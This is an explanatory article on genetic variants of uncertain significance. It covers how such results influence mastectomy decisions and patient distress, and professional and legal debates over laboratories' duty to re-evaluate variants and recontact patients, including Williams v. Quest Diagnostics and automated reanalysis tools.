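*Clinical Decision-Making in Patients with Variant of Uncertain Significance* (2017) compared BRCA VUS carriers with and without cancer. Those with cancer chose operations similar to those of average-risk patients. Those without cancer often had both breasts removed as a precaution, especially if a close relative had had breast cancer or their calculated risk was high. These women had other reasons for concern, so the VUS may not have been the main reason for surgery. Laboratories later reclassified the variants of 21 of the 97 patients, 95% of them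 as benign.

The largest recent study found that a VUS had almost no effect on care. *Utilization of Cancer Screening, Prevention, and Treatment in Women* (Nielsen, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used insurance claims for 50,657 women who had panel tests at one commercial laboratory between 2015 and 2023. Among the 22,699 with breast cancer, those with a VUS had the same rates of surgery, other treatment, preventive procedures and surveillance as those with a negative result. Among the 27,958 without cancer, the only difference was that women with a VUS had slightly more mammograms.

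Nielsen and Russell both listed Invitae as their employer in the disclosures for an earlier conference abstract on the same question, *Real-world cancer care utilization among patients with breast cancer*, by Kurian, Hughes and colleagues. As a testing company, Invitae benefits from evidence that uncertain results do no harm. Still, insurers' records of operations leave less room for bias than patients' recollections, and the sample is very large. A more serious limit is that claims do not record why a woman had an operation, so an average over thousands of patients could hide a few clinics that misread VUS results.

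A hospital in Miami may be one such place. Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, studied 326 women with cancer in one breast who could have had a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. Both breasts were removed in 23 of the 91 women with a VUS (25%) and 35 of the 235 with a negative result (15%). After adjustment for age, cancer stage, family history and other factors, the odds of having both breasts removed rather than a lumpectomy were 2.2 times as high after a VUS (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4). The 39.7% and 24.8% in the abstract are the shares of women with a VUS among those who had both breasts removed and among those who had a lumpectomy, though they are easy to misread as rates of double mastectomy.

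The counts reported by Nunez and colleagues do not support their claim that the association was especially strong for variants in breast cancer genes. Of the 23 women with a VUS who had both breasts removed, 8 had a VUS in a breast cancer gene (35%), compared with 16 of the 51 who had a lumpectomy (31%). The other 15 women who had both breasts removed had uncertain variants only in other genes. These women or their surgeons may have reacted to the word "variant" regardless of the gene, or the women may have differed in some way that the study did not measure, such as their fear of cancer. Nunez and colleagues also could not always establish whether a patient received her result before choosing her operation.

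Evidence from elsewhere is mostly reassuring. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns in Breast Cancer Patients* (Baydaş, Ökten and colleagues, 2026) covered 405 patients in Türkiye. Of those with a harmful variant in a high-risk gene, 62.6% had both breasts removed, compared with 9.9% of those with a VUS. The study included no patients with negative results, so it shows that doctors treated a VUS differently from a harmful variant, but not that a VUS had no influence. *Rates of Variants of Uncertain Significance Among Patients With Breast Cancer* (Abdel-Razeq, Tamimi and colleagues, 2022), a study in Jordan, found that a VUS had no meaningful effect on surgery. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, whose literature search ended in August 2020, also found no significant difference in surgery between patients with uncertain and benign results.

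These studies suggest that doctors now rarely treat a VUS as a harmful variant, but that practice varies between hospitals. They mostly cover breast cancer, where clinicians have decades of experience with BRCA tests, so misuse could be more common in fields that adopted genetic testing recently.

### How a VUS becomes a diagnosis

Surgery is the most visible misuse of a VUS, but a patient or doctor can also accept one as the explanation for an illness. Yost, Ruark and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into BRCA Cancer Predisposition from Integrated Germline and Somatic Analyses*, describe a common assumption that a VUS is probably pathogenic if its carrier has breast or ovarian cancer. This assumption double-counts evidence, because the 10% prior already allows for patients like Joan having had a reason to be tested.

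Leaving uncertain results out of reports would not prevent every unnecessary operation, because more confident classifications can also be wrong. *Imprecise Medicine*, a 2021 review of BRCA2 variants, recounts a newspaper report about a family in which several women had preventive surgery after a laboratory found a "likely" pathogenic BRCA variant. The laboratory later reclassified the variant as benign.

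### How patients feel while they wait

Patients worry more after a VUS than after a negative result, but less than after a pathogenic one. *Clinical and psychological outcomes of receiving a variant of uncertain significance* (2020) pooled 15 studies of panel tests and genome sequencing, and found more concern about the test among patients with a VUS than among those with a negative result. *Psychological and health behaviour outcomes following multi-gene panel testing*, a review of tests for breast and ovarian cancer risk, reports that concern and distress were highest among people with a pathogenic variant.

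In a more recent study, *Precision medicine and parental experience*, Weaver, Flynn and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 218 parents of children with cancer at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis. The parents completed them after genetic counsellors gave them their child's results. The data come from 2015 to 2019. The estimated distress score was 7.8 after a negative result, about 9.1 after a VUS and 14.7 after a harmful variant. The difference between the first two scores is small enough to be due to chance.

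Parents completed the first questionnaire a median of 264 days after the result, so the study would have missed distress that faded within weeks. It also included only parents who spoke English and had agreed to receive results. Parents elsewhere may have less help understanding a VUS.

Parents reported more relief and happiness after a VUS than after a negative result (3.7 compared with 2.1 on a ten-point scale). Some may have welcomed a possible explanation for their child's cancer, which would be a problem if they took it for a confirmed one. Parents of children with a VUS also felt more certain at the second questionnaire than at the first (an average of 3.7 compared with 3.3 out of 5). Weaver and colleagues interpret this as parents' growing confidence in their understanding. The questionnaire did not test whether that understanding was correct, and a parent who wrongly believed the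 VUS had caused the cancer could also have felt certain.

### Should a VUS ever guide care?

US cancer societies tell doctors that a VUS should not affect treatment, according to Baydaş and colleagues. Izatt says that relatives should not have tests or treatment because of a VUS in the family either. For example, a child with one of the most dangerous RET variants needs their thyroid removed before the age of one, but no surgeon should do this because of a variant that may be harmless.

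The rule still allows care based on other risks. At a German university hospital described in *Moderate-risk variants in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer*, a VUS does not lead to immediate intervention. But at the time of the study, German patients who had developed breast cancer before 45 could join an intensive screening programme until the age of 50, whatever their genetic result.

The argument for exceptions is that the probability needed to justify an action depends on the action. Suppose that acting on a harmful variant brings a benefit B, and acting on a harmless one does harm H. If p is the probability that the variant is harmful, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is:

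p = H / (H + B)

A 90% threshold therefore suits an action that does nine times as much harm when the variant is harmless as good when it is harmful. But if a toxic reaction to a drug would be nine times as bad as the drawbacks of an alternative, the threshold for avoiding the drug is 10%, which even a VUS-mid would pass. The exceptions for drug reactions and newborns fit this reasoning because a doctor can often choose another drug or confirm a baby's disease with a further test, while removing a healthy woman's ovaries has no such safeguard.

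The main weakness is that the probability depends on a 10% prior, which is probably too high for healthy people. Doctors would also have to judge each case separately, and the 2017 survey showed that many surgeons did not follow even the simple rule. Fewer than half of the respondents to the ACMG survey supported reporting VUS-high variants in most tests of healthy people.

Laboratories that have reported uncertain results to healthy people have provided extra support. The Laboratory for Molecular Medicine reported VUS-high variants to healthy participants in the MedSeq research project, which recorded the sessions in which doctors explained the results, offered further sessions to anyone with questions, and had staff ready to intervene if a doctor mismanaged a result. Few ordinary clinics could do the same, so Mighton and colleagues limit the exceptions to settings with genetic counselling.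 They also ask laboratories to track what happens to each subclass under SVC v4.0.

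## Is there a duty to re-evaluate results and recontact patients?

Professional bodies in North America and Europe broadly agree that a laboratory should tell the clinician when it reclassifies a variant in a way that matters for care, and that the clinician should then make a reasonable effort to reach the patient. These bodies do not require laboratories to keep reviewing old results. Legal scholars have found no law or court decision that makes any of this compulsory.

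Joan's downgrade took three steps. Her laboratory re-evaluated the variant and sent her counsellor an amended report, and then somebody had to find Joan. People often use "duty to recontact" for all three steps, but the arguments for each differ, and so do the people who might hold the duty.

### Who should look at the evidence again?

The laboratory that classified a variant is the obvious candidate for re-evaluating it. It holds the original evidence, employs people who classify variants, and learns of new carriers when it tests other patients. *Genetic Duties* (Roberts and Foulkes, 2020), a law review article, borrows the principle from accident law that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can do so most cheaply, and concludes that the duty to re-evaluate should therefore fall on the laboratory.

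Sentell and Zawati (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, cite a survey in which 59% of clinicians but only 39% of laboratory directors thought laboratories should start a re-evaluation. Directors mostly want the clinician or the patient to ask for one. This is reasonable, because a laboratory does not know when a patient develops new symptoms or a relative falls ill, and either could change the evidence.

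Part of the disagreement comes from treating reinterpretation and reanalysis as the same task. *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* (Carrieri, Howard and colleagues, 2018), the recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics (ESHG), separates them. Reinterpretation means re-evaluating variants that the laboratory has already found. In a reanalysis, the laboratory goes back to the patient's stored raw data and looks at genes that nobody had linked to the condition at the time of the test. Re-evaluating one variant can help everyone who carries it. A reanalysis helps one patient and her family, but it can still be well worth doing. Sentell and Zawati cite studies in which it produced a diagnosis in another 13% to 22% of unsolved cases.

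### Who should pass on the news?

When a laboratory reclassifies a variant, only the laboratory knows, so hardly anyone disputes that it should tell the clinician. Carrieri and colleagues, drawing on a study of Dutch laboratories, note that laboratories differ over which changes are worth reporting. Laboratories also have to decide which patients are affected, because the new class applies to every earlier patient with the variant.

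The 2015 guidelines from the ESHG and EuroGentest, a European network for the quality of genetic testing, make the laboratory responsible for contacting the clinicians of all patients a reclassification may affect. According to Sentell and Zawati, however, 2024 advice from the Canadian College of Medical Geneticists (CCMG) recognises no current duty to search for other patients with the same variant. If Joan's laboratory had re-evaluated her variant only because it turned up in an unrelated patient, it would have had to trace and amend Joan's old report under the European guidelines. Under the Canadian advice, it could have reported the new class for the other patient and left Joan's report as it was.

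Most proposals make the clinician who ordered the test responsible for telling the patient, since that clinician has the patient's contact details and can explain what the change means. Patients tend to agree. The American Society of Human Genetics statement *The Responsibility to Recontact Research Participants After Reinterpretation* (Bombard, Brothers and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which 69% to 97% of patients and research participants held doctors responsible for recontacting them about developments that could improve their care.

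Some writers have suggested that laboratories could tell patients directly. Sentell and Zawati cite a warning from Ellen Wright Clayton and other legal scholars that a laboratory that did so would enter a clinical relationship with the patient and take on responsibilities it might not foresee. The ordering clinician is not an ideal messenger either, since a geneticist may have met the patient only once. The focus-group study *DNA sequencing in oncology* (2024) points out that recontact also reverses the usual order in medicine, in which the patient approaches the clinician first.

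If laboratories have a duty to report reclassifications but no duty to look for them, a laboratory that never re-evaluates a variant cannot fail in its duty. Few laboratories will stop re-evaluating for that reason, because new carriers still prompt reviews. But a family that is the only one with its variant depends on someone asking for a review.

### What the professional bodies ask

ACMG's *Duty to re-contact*, the oldest statement, from 1999, gave the job to the family doctor. It reasoned that geneticists rarely stay in touch with their patients and could not trace them years later, since some 40 million people changed address every year. Primary care doctors knew the family and could ask the genetics clinic for news, especially when a patient married or planned a child. *Recontacting in medical genetics* points out that family doctors may know little about new genetics, and that some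 patients do not want them to know about the test. It adds that the statement gave no guidance to a genetics clinic that makes the discovery itself, which is the usual situation when a laboratory reclassifies a variant.

The ACMG statement *Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (David, Best and colleagues, 2019) describes recontact as a responsibility that the ordering clinician, the laboratory and the patient share. The laboratory informs the clinician of a reclassification, and the clinician makes "reasonable efforts" to reach the patient. Patients should keep their contact details up to date, report changes in their health or family history, and ask for an update at moments such as a planned pregnancy or a sudden death in the family. They may also decline recontact.

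In practice, much of the responsibility for recontact falls on the patient. David and colleagues advise clinicians to explain, in conversation and in writing, that they cannot promise recontact unless the patient initiates it. They acknowledge that patients may not know which events should prompt a call, and that language, literacy and unfamiliarity with the health system can make calling harder. Carrieri and colleagues fear that relying on patients would favour the educated and well-off, who are better at asking for help and often need it less.

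*Points to consider in the reevaluation and reanalysis of genomic test results* (Deignan, Chung and colleagues, 2019), a companion statement for laboratories, recommends that they have policies for re-evaluation and answer requests promptly, but does not require routine reviews. Neither statement sets a timetable, and Joshua Deignan, a co-author of both, told the laboratory magazine CLN that this was deliberate. Sentell and Zawati think the two statements may conflict, because one makes the laboratory responsible for reporting changes while the other does not specify who should start a re-evaluation. The statements are consistent if a laboratory must report any reclassification it makes but need not look for variants to reclassify.

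Only the ASHG sets a deadline. In its statement, which applies to researchers who have already given participants their results, Bombard and colleagues strongly recommend trying to recontact participants if the new interpretation concerns the condition under study or is likely to affect their medical care. They recommend recontact less firmly for other changes into or out of the pathogenic and likely pathogenic classes. Strongly recommended recontact should happen within six months of the reinterpretation. ASHG's *Recontacting Participants after Reinterpretation of Genetic and Genomic Research Results* (2019), a one-page flowchart of the same advice, counts the six months from when the researchers identify the reinterpreted variant. Researchers must make a good-faith effort and document it, but they have no responsibility to search data or literature for changes.

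The researchers' responsibility ends when the study's funding runs out, its ethics protocol closes, or the data no longer identify the participants. Bombard and colleagues justify the funding limit by arguing that participants accepted risks so that the study could produce knowledge, and that recontact should not use up the money needed to finish it. Because researchers might call recontact impracticable when it is merely inconvenient, they want an ethics board or a similar body to decide whether it is practicable. The funding limit is still arbitrary for the participant, since a harmful variant is just as dangerous after the grant ends.

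The European recommendations are softer. Carrieri and colleagues consider it desirable to recontact patients, where possible, about findings of clinical or personal use to them, but state that there is no duty to do so. They want health systems to set money aside for recontact and each country to write its own policy. Until then, they say, clinics should do the best they can with limited resources.

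Goh (2024), in *Canadian College of Medical Geneticists*, likewise finds no legal duty but a possible responsibility shared by laboratory staff, ordering clinicians and patients. Sentell and Zawati describe the college's advice as a push-and-pull model. Clinicians pull updates by asking the laboratory for them when the patient's condition has changed or enough time has passed. Laboratories push out significant reclassifications, and the clinician then makes a reasonable effort to reach the patient. The guidelines of Durkie and colleagues similarly require British laboratories to store variant data and to prioritise reporting changes that affect care.

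| Statement | Who re-evaluates | Who tells the patient | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACMG, 1999 | The genetics clinic, when someone asks | The primary care doctor | None |
| David and colleagues and Deignan and colleagues, for the ACMG, 2019 | The laboratory, under its own policy | The ordering clinician | None, by design |
| Bombard and colleagues, for the ASHG, 2019 (research only) | Nobody has to search | Ideally whoever returned the first result | Attempt within six months; responsibility ends with the funding |
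| Carrieri and colleagues, for the ESHG, 2018 | Shared, with laboratories well placed to start | Clinicians, where resources allow | Each country decides |
| Goh, for the CCMG, 2024 | The laboratory, under its own policy on requests | The ordering clinician | Clinicians may ask again after enough time |

Sentell and Zawati's own proposal differs from these statements mainly in asking laboratories to monitor the variants they have already reported. Laboratories would use set criteria, such as a new classification rule from a ClinGen panel, to decide when to re-evaluate a variant. They would send an amended report if the change mattered for care, and would post the new class in ClinVar. Clinicians would request a reanalysis when a patient's symptoms or family history changed, and would handle recontact. Patients would keep their details current, and health systems would maintain records that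 link each patient to her variants.

This division makes sense because each party acts on the information it already has. It would also help a family whose variant never turns up again, provided that the criteria covered its gene. But Sentell and Zawati do not estimate the cost of the monitoring, and they leave funders and policymakers to arrange payment. They also do not assert a legal duty, so a laboratory that ignored the model would face no penalty.

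### What a negligence claim would need

Without a specific statute, a patient who never received an update would probably have to sue for negligence. In the United States, the patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. Roberts and Foulkes imagine a woman of sub-Saharan African ancestry whose BRCA1 test finds a VUS in 2010. The laboratory reclassifies the variant as pathogenic in 2015, but nobody tells her. In 2020, aged 37, she learns she has advanced breast cancer.

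Her doctor owed her a duty of care in 2010, but such duties usually end with the treatment. Roberts and Foulkes identify some duties that might last longer. A doctor may not abandon a patient who still needs care, and in 2005 the Indiana Supreme Court held that a provider who knows of a treatment's dangers may have to warn past patients after a recall. A reclassification resembles a recall because in both cases the danger comes to light after the service has ended. The comparison is imperfect because a recalled treatment exposes the patient to a new danger, while a laboratory that fails to update a report leaves her with a risk she was born with.

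Whether the laboratory owed her anything depends on the state. A survey by Foulkes, Roberts and colleagues found that six states list laboratories or their staff as health care providers in their malpractice statutes, and that courts in another fifteen have treated laboratories that way. Courts in four states have ruled that laboratories are not providers, and the law is unclear in the other twenty-five. Health care providers owe patients a higher standard of care, but malpractice law may cap damages and give patients less time to sue.

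Courts have traditionally decided whether a doctor or laboratory breached its duty by asking whether it followed the custom of its profession. That standard would not help the woman much. In a European survey, 100 of 105 genetics centres had recontacted patients at some point, but only 37 did so routinely. In *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing*, a survey of professionals who care for pregnant women, 21.4% would recontact a patient about a VUS reclassified many years after the test. More than a dozen US states have rejected the custom standard and ask instead whether the defendant acted reasonably.

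A common way to judge reasonableness is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by its severity (L):

B < P × L

Invented figures show how differently the formula treats recontacting patients and re-evaluating their results. If a patient whose variant has been reclassified as pathogenic has a 5% chance of avoiding a $1 million loss by hearing about it, telling her is worth $50,000 on average. That is far more than a telephone call costs, so it is hard to justify not telling her about a known upgrade.

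For an uncertain variant that nobody has reviewed, the expected benefit is much smaller. About 15 of every 1,000 uncertain variants at Invitae were upgraded over eight years, so reviewing a variant with one carrier would be worth about $750 over that time. If a review costs $100, one review in eight years passes the test, but yearly reviews, at $800 in total, narrowly fail. In the four laboratories that use subclasses, about 4% of VUS-high variants and no VUS-low variants became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, which makes reviewing a VUS-high variant worth about $2,100. A duty to review VUS-high variants regularly is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to review every variant.

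Real juries rarely have such numbers, as the judge Richard Posner has pointed out, so they rely more on their sense of what is reasonable. What seems reasonable could also depend on the defendant. Roberts and Foulkes note that a rural family doctor may have fewer resources than a geneticist at a large hospital, but may know the patient personally and be able to recontact them with just a phone call.

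The woman would still have to prove that not being told harmed her. She might have declined surgery anyway, or the cancer might have killed her even if her doctors had caught it earlier. If she had never developed cancer, she would probably have no claim, however careless the laboratory had been.

### Williams v. Quest Diagnostics

Legal writers on reclassification often discuss the case of Christian Williams, a boy who began having seizures at four months old. When his seizures grew worse despite treatment, his doctors suggested a genetic test. Athena Diagnostics, a laboratory owned by Quest Diagnostics, found a variant in the gene SCN1A and reported its significance as uncertain. Some variants in this gene cause Dravet syndrome, a severe seizure disorder that certain seizure drugs make worse. Relying on the report, Christian's doctors dismissed that diagnosis and kept him on such drugs.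 He died after a seizure in 2008, when he was almost three.

Years later his mother, Amy Williams, found studies, published before the test, that linked his variant to Dravet syndrome. Foulkes writes in *Genetic Villains* that the laboratory director who signed off on Christian's results was an author of one of them. Williams sued in 2016, arguing that her son would not have had the fatal seizure if his doctors had known the right diagnosis and treated him accordingly.

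The laboratory argued that it was a health care provider under South Carolina law, so the shorter malpractice deadline applied and she had sued too late. The federal court hearing the case referred the question of the laboratory's status to the South Carolina Supreme Court, which ruled in 2018 that it was a health care provider. The federal court still refused to dismiss the whole lawsuit, because some claims could count as ordinary negligence, which has a longer deadline.

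The laboratory eventually won the case. Sentell and Zawati, relying on a 2020 news report, write that the court found too little evidence that the classification had caused Christian's death. Foulkes suggests that the laboratory may have judged two publications too few to call the variant harmful.

The case did not decide whether laboratories must update old results. Williams argued that the laboratory had misclassified the variant from the start, when the evidence was already published. The case does show how hard it is to prove causation, even for a mother who could point to a specific drug, a specific diagnosis and a paper by the laboratory's own staff. The woman in Roberts and Foulkes's example would find this harder, because she would have to show what she would have done with five years' notice.

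The state court's ruling also has a drawback for patients whose results change late. Some states set a final deadline for malpractice claims that applies even if the patient has not yet discovered the harm. If that deadline runs from the original report, a claim over a variant reclassified ten years later could expire before the reclassification. The patient would then have to persuade the court that the failure to update was a separate wrong with its own starting date. Roberts and Foulkes think that learning of an important reclassification might create a new duty, but no court had ruled on this when they wrote.

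### The law in other countries

English courts judge a doctor by the practice of a responsible body of professional opinion, as long as that practice stands up to logical analysis. Carrieri and colleagues conclude that a legal duty to recontact is unlikely to arise while clinics handle it case by case. If most clinics began recontacting patients routinely, the courts could come to expect it. Professional statements may therefore shape the law even with a disclaimer that they create no duty. Bombard and colleagues did not intend their own statement as a legal standard, but they acknowledge that courts might find it useful.

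In the civil-law countries of continental Europe, a patient has to show fault, damage and a causal link between them. The damage can include the loss of an opportunity for treatment. That might help someone in Amy Williams's position, who could try to prove that her child lost a chance of treatment instead of proving that he would have lived.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, patients can request their genetic data, but clinics do not have to re-evaluate the data or contact patients unprompted. When Carrieri and colleagues wrote, Norway did not allow clinics to recontact former patients at all, so patients had to contact the clinic themselves or get a new referral.

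Sentell and Zawati wrote in October 2025 that no law explicitly required routine re-evaluation and that no court had held anyone liable for failing to do it. They cite a 2021 legal article, which is good evidence of the law up to that year, but they may have missed a later statute or judgment.

### The case for a legal duty

Roberts and Foulkes want courts to recognise two duties, one for laboratories to reinterpret results and one for ordering doctors to recontact patients. They also want laboratories and doctors to tell patients in advance that results can change and which updates they will or will not provide. The legal duties would mainly protect people tested before such policies existed. Courts would decide case by case what counts as a breach, so a small specialist laboratory would not be held to the same standard as a company that tests millions of people.

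The main reason for a duty is that the patient cannot protect herself, because she does not know that her variant has been reclassified and may have taken "uncertain" to mean "negative". Patients from groups with little data in variant databases receive more uncertain results, so they have more to lose when nobody updates them. Sentell and Zawati cite Paul Appelbaum and colleagues' ethical argument that ordering a test creates a continuing obligation to the patient, and that a laboratory that stops re-evaluating her result risks abandoning her.

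Bombard and colleagues also argue from honesty that researchers have a limited obligation to correct a result they gave someone and now know to be wrong. This applies most clearly to confident results. Someone who was told that her variant was pathogenic, and who may be planning surgery, needs to know that it is no longer classified that way. The argument applies less to a VUS, because nobody claimed to know what the variant did. Bombard and colleagues accordingly say in their explanation that upgrading a VUS does not create a strong responsibility. This fits poorly with their recommendation, which strongly favours recontact whenever the change would affect medical care, as many upgrades would.

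Roberts and Foulkes also cite the family whose preventive operations were based on a classification that was later changed. Seven relatives had their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed in 2016 and 2017, and two of them also had both breasts removed. The call with the new classification came in the autumn of 2019. This is a strong argument for accurate classification but a weaker one for recontact, because the laboratory changed the class only after the operations, so faster notice would not have prevented them. An earlier re-evaluation might have, but only if the evidence for reclassifying the variant already existed.

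### Objections and replies

Watts and Newson (2023) argue that routinely re-evaluating every classification is impractical. According to Sentell and Zawati, Watts and Newson accept that clinicians have a continuing duty of care, but deny that it extends this far, since nobody offers the tests on the condition that every VUS will be reassessed. They want laboratories to focus on pathogenic classifications, especially those that have a high risk of being wrong or are common in underrepresented populations. They make exceptions for uncertain variants that look clinically relevant and for laboratories that have accepted payment for re-evaluation. In a summary for a BMJ blog, they add that counselling patients about uncertainty would be a better investment.

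This is a good argument against reviewing everything, but not against passing on what a laboratory has already found. The argument would also be weaker if software could do most of the searching, as Watts and Newson accept. Counselling cannot fully replace updates, because a woman who understands that her result is uncertain still cannot act on an upgrade she never hears about.

Clinics can lose touch with patients who move, change their names or switch doctors, and the clinician who ordered a test may have retired. This is a reason to limit the duty to a reasonable or good-faith effort, as the ACMG and ASHG do, but it doesn't excuse a clinic that makes no attempt. David and colleagues point out that online patient portals and electronic records have made it easier to reach patients, although different hospitals' systems often do not connect. They expect that legal requirements may change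 as recontact becomes less burdensome.

An open-ended duty to re-evaluate results could, in theory, leave a laboratory that tests a newborn liable for updating her results for eighty years. Many laboratories already prefer tests limited to well-understood genes, partly to reduce their legal risk, according to work by Gary Marchant and colleagues that Sentell and Zawati cite. A broad duty could push more laboratories to limit their tests, and patients would miss diagnoses as a result. A fixed period would help, and the ASHG's rule for research shows that a professional body can set one, but clinical laboratories have no natural end point like the close of a grant. In the survey that Sentell and Zawati cite, 74% of laboratory staff thought the responsibility to re-evaluate should have no fixed end.

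Foulkes, writing without Roberts, doubts that lawsuits are the best remedy. She would rather reward laboratories for re-evaluating results, because the work is expensive and usually unprofitable, and laboratories compete. She compares them to class-action lawyers, who combine many small claims that are worthless separately and keep much of the proceeds because their work benefits the public. She suggests that laboratories become benefit corporations, which commit to a public purpose as well as to profit, and that they write contracts that protect their business while supporting recontact.

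Like *Genetic Duties*, her approach starts with policies that laboratories announce in advance. But incentives work only if someone rewards the better laboratory. Joan's counsellor chose the laboratory for her, probably based on price, speed and accuracy, and could easily have overlooked a promise to review variants years later. A contract could also state that the laboratory will provide no updates.

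Some patients would rather not know about new results. They may not want to reopen a painful period of their lives, and the results can affect insurance or cause conflict within a family. In a Dutch study, 83% of the parents recontacted about new tests for a child with an intellectual disability were pleased, but others reported grief, anger or fear. Even some British patients who had benefited from recontact described complicated feelings about it.

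Professional bodies let patients decline recontact, but clinicians do not always feel bound by that choice. Carrieri and colleagues cite a British survey in which many genetics professionals said they would recontact a patient about important new findings even if she had asked them not to. The ESHG holds that a patient's wish not to know does not automatically override professional responsibilities when her own health or that of close relatives is at stake. There is a reasonable case for this, because a patient who declines in advance does not know what the new findings will be. A woman who wanted no further news about a VUS may feel differently about a pathogenic variant that her daughters could have inherited.

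Clinics could avoid many of these conflicts by asking about recontact before the test and telling patients who would initiate it. But of 58 consent forms for clinical sequencing that Carrieri and colleagues discuss, only 23 mentioned recontact for clinical purposes, and only four asked for separate consent to it. The forms also differed on who would initiate contact. In eight, the laboratory would contact the clinician, in eight it would contact the patient, and in six the patient was advised to check with the clinician.

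## Does an updated result reach the patient?

An updated result often reaches the patient, but it can get lost at any step. *Imprecision medicine* (2025), by Andrew Stergachis of the Brotman Baty Institute in Seattle and his colleagues, compared the variant classifications in 5,158 patients' health records and test reports with those in ClinVar. Genetics clinics at two academic medical centres had seen the patients between 2015 and 2024. At least 1.6% of the classifications that clinicians were using were out of date. In 26 instances the laboratory had posted a new classification in ClinVar but nobody had told the patient.

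That is about one instance for every 200 patients. In *Imprecision Medicine*, the Brotman Baty Institute's announcement of the study, Stergachis says the number is small but should be zero. The 1.6% is a minimum, because the comparison can detect only changes posted in ClinVar. If nobody has re-evaluated a variant, the health record and ClinVar still show the same old class.

An updated result has to go through seven steps to reach a patient and their relatives. Something prompts a laboratory to re-evaluate the variant, the class changes, the laboratory updates ClinVar, it sends an amended report, a clinician reads the report, the clinician tells the patient, and the patient's relatives hear about it. The process probably fails most often at the first step.

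### What prompts a laboratory to look again?

Fortuno, Cops and colleagues (2024), in *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants identified in a national-level review*, collected 944 distinct uncertain variants in six cancer genes from the databases of 11 Australian clinics. ClinVar already had a settled class for 231 of them (24%), either from an expert panel or from several laboratories that agreed. Twenty of the 231 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Fortuno and colleagues applied the current rules for each gene to the other 713, which would reclassify another 20 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 546 as benign or likely benign.

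The Australian share is far above Seattle's 1.6% because it covers only variants that the clinics had recorded as uncertain, in genes that expert panels have studied closely. The Seattle figure covers classifications of every kind. A clinic's database may also lag behind what its patients have heard.

Six laboratories that serve the Australian clinics rated how often different events led them to review a variant, from 1 (least often) to 5 (most often). Requests from clinics for updated information averaged 3.8 and new evidence about the variant 3.0. Scheduled reviews averaged 1.8, new expert panel classifications 1.5, and new ClinVar entries from other laboratories 0.8. Only two of the six reviewed their uncertain variants on a schedule. All six cited a lack of resources.

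| Trigger | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician's request | The clinician knows about new symptoms and newly affected relatives | Patients whose clinician never asks |
| A new patient with the same variant | The new case brings fresh evidence | Variants found in only one family |
| A fixed interval | Every variant gets a review | Staff spend time on variants with no new evidence |
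| Automated monitoring | The laboratory can react within weeks | Evidence that is not in the databases |

Clinicians often intend to request a reanalysis but don't. In *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that only 754 (15%) of the 4,975 patients at Boston Children's Hospital whose notes mentioned reanalysis had received one. White patients were more likely to get a reanalysis (9%) than patients from other groups (5%). The testing laboratory changed the report for 76 of the 440 patients (17%) whose data it reanalysed at a clinician's request, so patients who didn't get a reanalysis may have missed a changed result.

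British laboratories also rely on requests. According to Izatt, they don't systematically review old variants, but a clinician may ask for another review after three to five years, or sooner if new evidence appears.

Reviewing a variant again when a new patient has it takes little extra work, since the laboratory has to classify it for that patient anyway. But this never happens for a variant that turns up only once, as most did in the study by Bennett and colleagues.

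A fixed interval would cover those variants. *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders*, a Frankfurt study, recommends a review at least every five years. In the study, the class changed for half or more of the variants from 2017 to 2019, but for only about one in seven from 2020 and 2021. With only 53 variants, this is slim support for five years in particular. One of the study's three upgrades also shows that a scheduled review can spread an error. The variant became likely pathogenic because another laboratory had called it that in ClinVar, which counted as evidence under the "reputable source" criterion that ClinGen now advises against. Without that criterion, it would have stayed uncertain.

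### Automated reanalysis

Software can compare stored data with the latest databases every month. Talos, a free tool built by Australian researchers, the Broad Institute and Microsoft, uses ClinVar and a public list of the genes linked to each disease. When rerun, it returns only variants whose evidence has changed since the last run. Microsoft's *Talos*, written by the tool's developers, reports that the tool produced 241 diagnoses in a group of 4,735 undiagnosed people. Accredited laboratories confirmed that the variants behind all 241 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

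Reclassified variants and other new evidence about single variants accounted for 22% of these diagnoses. Another 32% came from newly discovered links between genes and diseases, and 45% from better analysis, such as looking for types of variant that the original test did not cover. On average, a patient received a diagnosis 32 days after the decisive evidence became public.

The Boston team built its own software, which scores variants by how closely they resemble those the testing laboratory had reported in other patients. The team ran it on 2,144 patients. Most had no variant on their original report, and for the rest, the hospital had no usable list of what the laboratory had reported.

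Larger gains have come from projects in which experts did more of the work. *Genomic Reanalysis of a Pan-European Rare Disease Resource Yields New Diagnoses* describes Solve-RD, in which specialists from 37 European centres reviewed the data together. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, most of which reanalysed data about two years after the first test.

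| Project | Who had no diagnosis before | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of 29 studies | Patients in many separate projects | 10% |
| Solve-RD | 6,004 families | 506 (8.4%) |
| Talos | 4,735 people | 241, in 238 people (5.0%) |
| Boston pilot | 2,144 patients | 33 that clinicians thought likely (1.5%) |

The patients differed, and the Boston team had set its software to limit false alarms, even if that meant missing some diagnoses. It still flagged 310 variants in 253 patients, and only 45 variants in 42 patients remained after two rounds of expert review. Reviewers most often rejected a variant because the disease linked to the gene didn't match the patient's symptoms.

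In the team's own validation, the laboratory had reported 74% of the pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants that the software flagged. In the pilot, only 15% of flagged variants passed review, probably mainly because the laboratory had already examined these patients and found nothing, so few harmful variants were left to find. Any reanalysis of negative results will have this problem.

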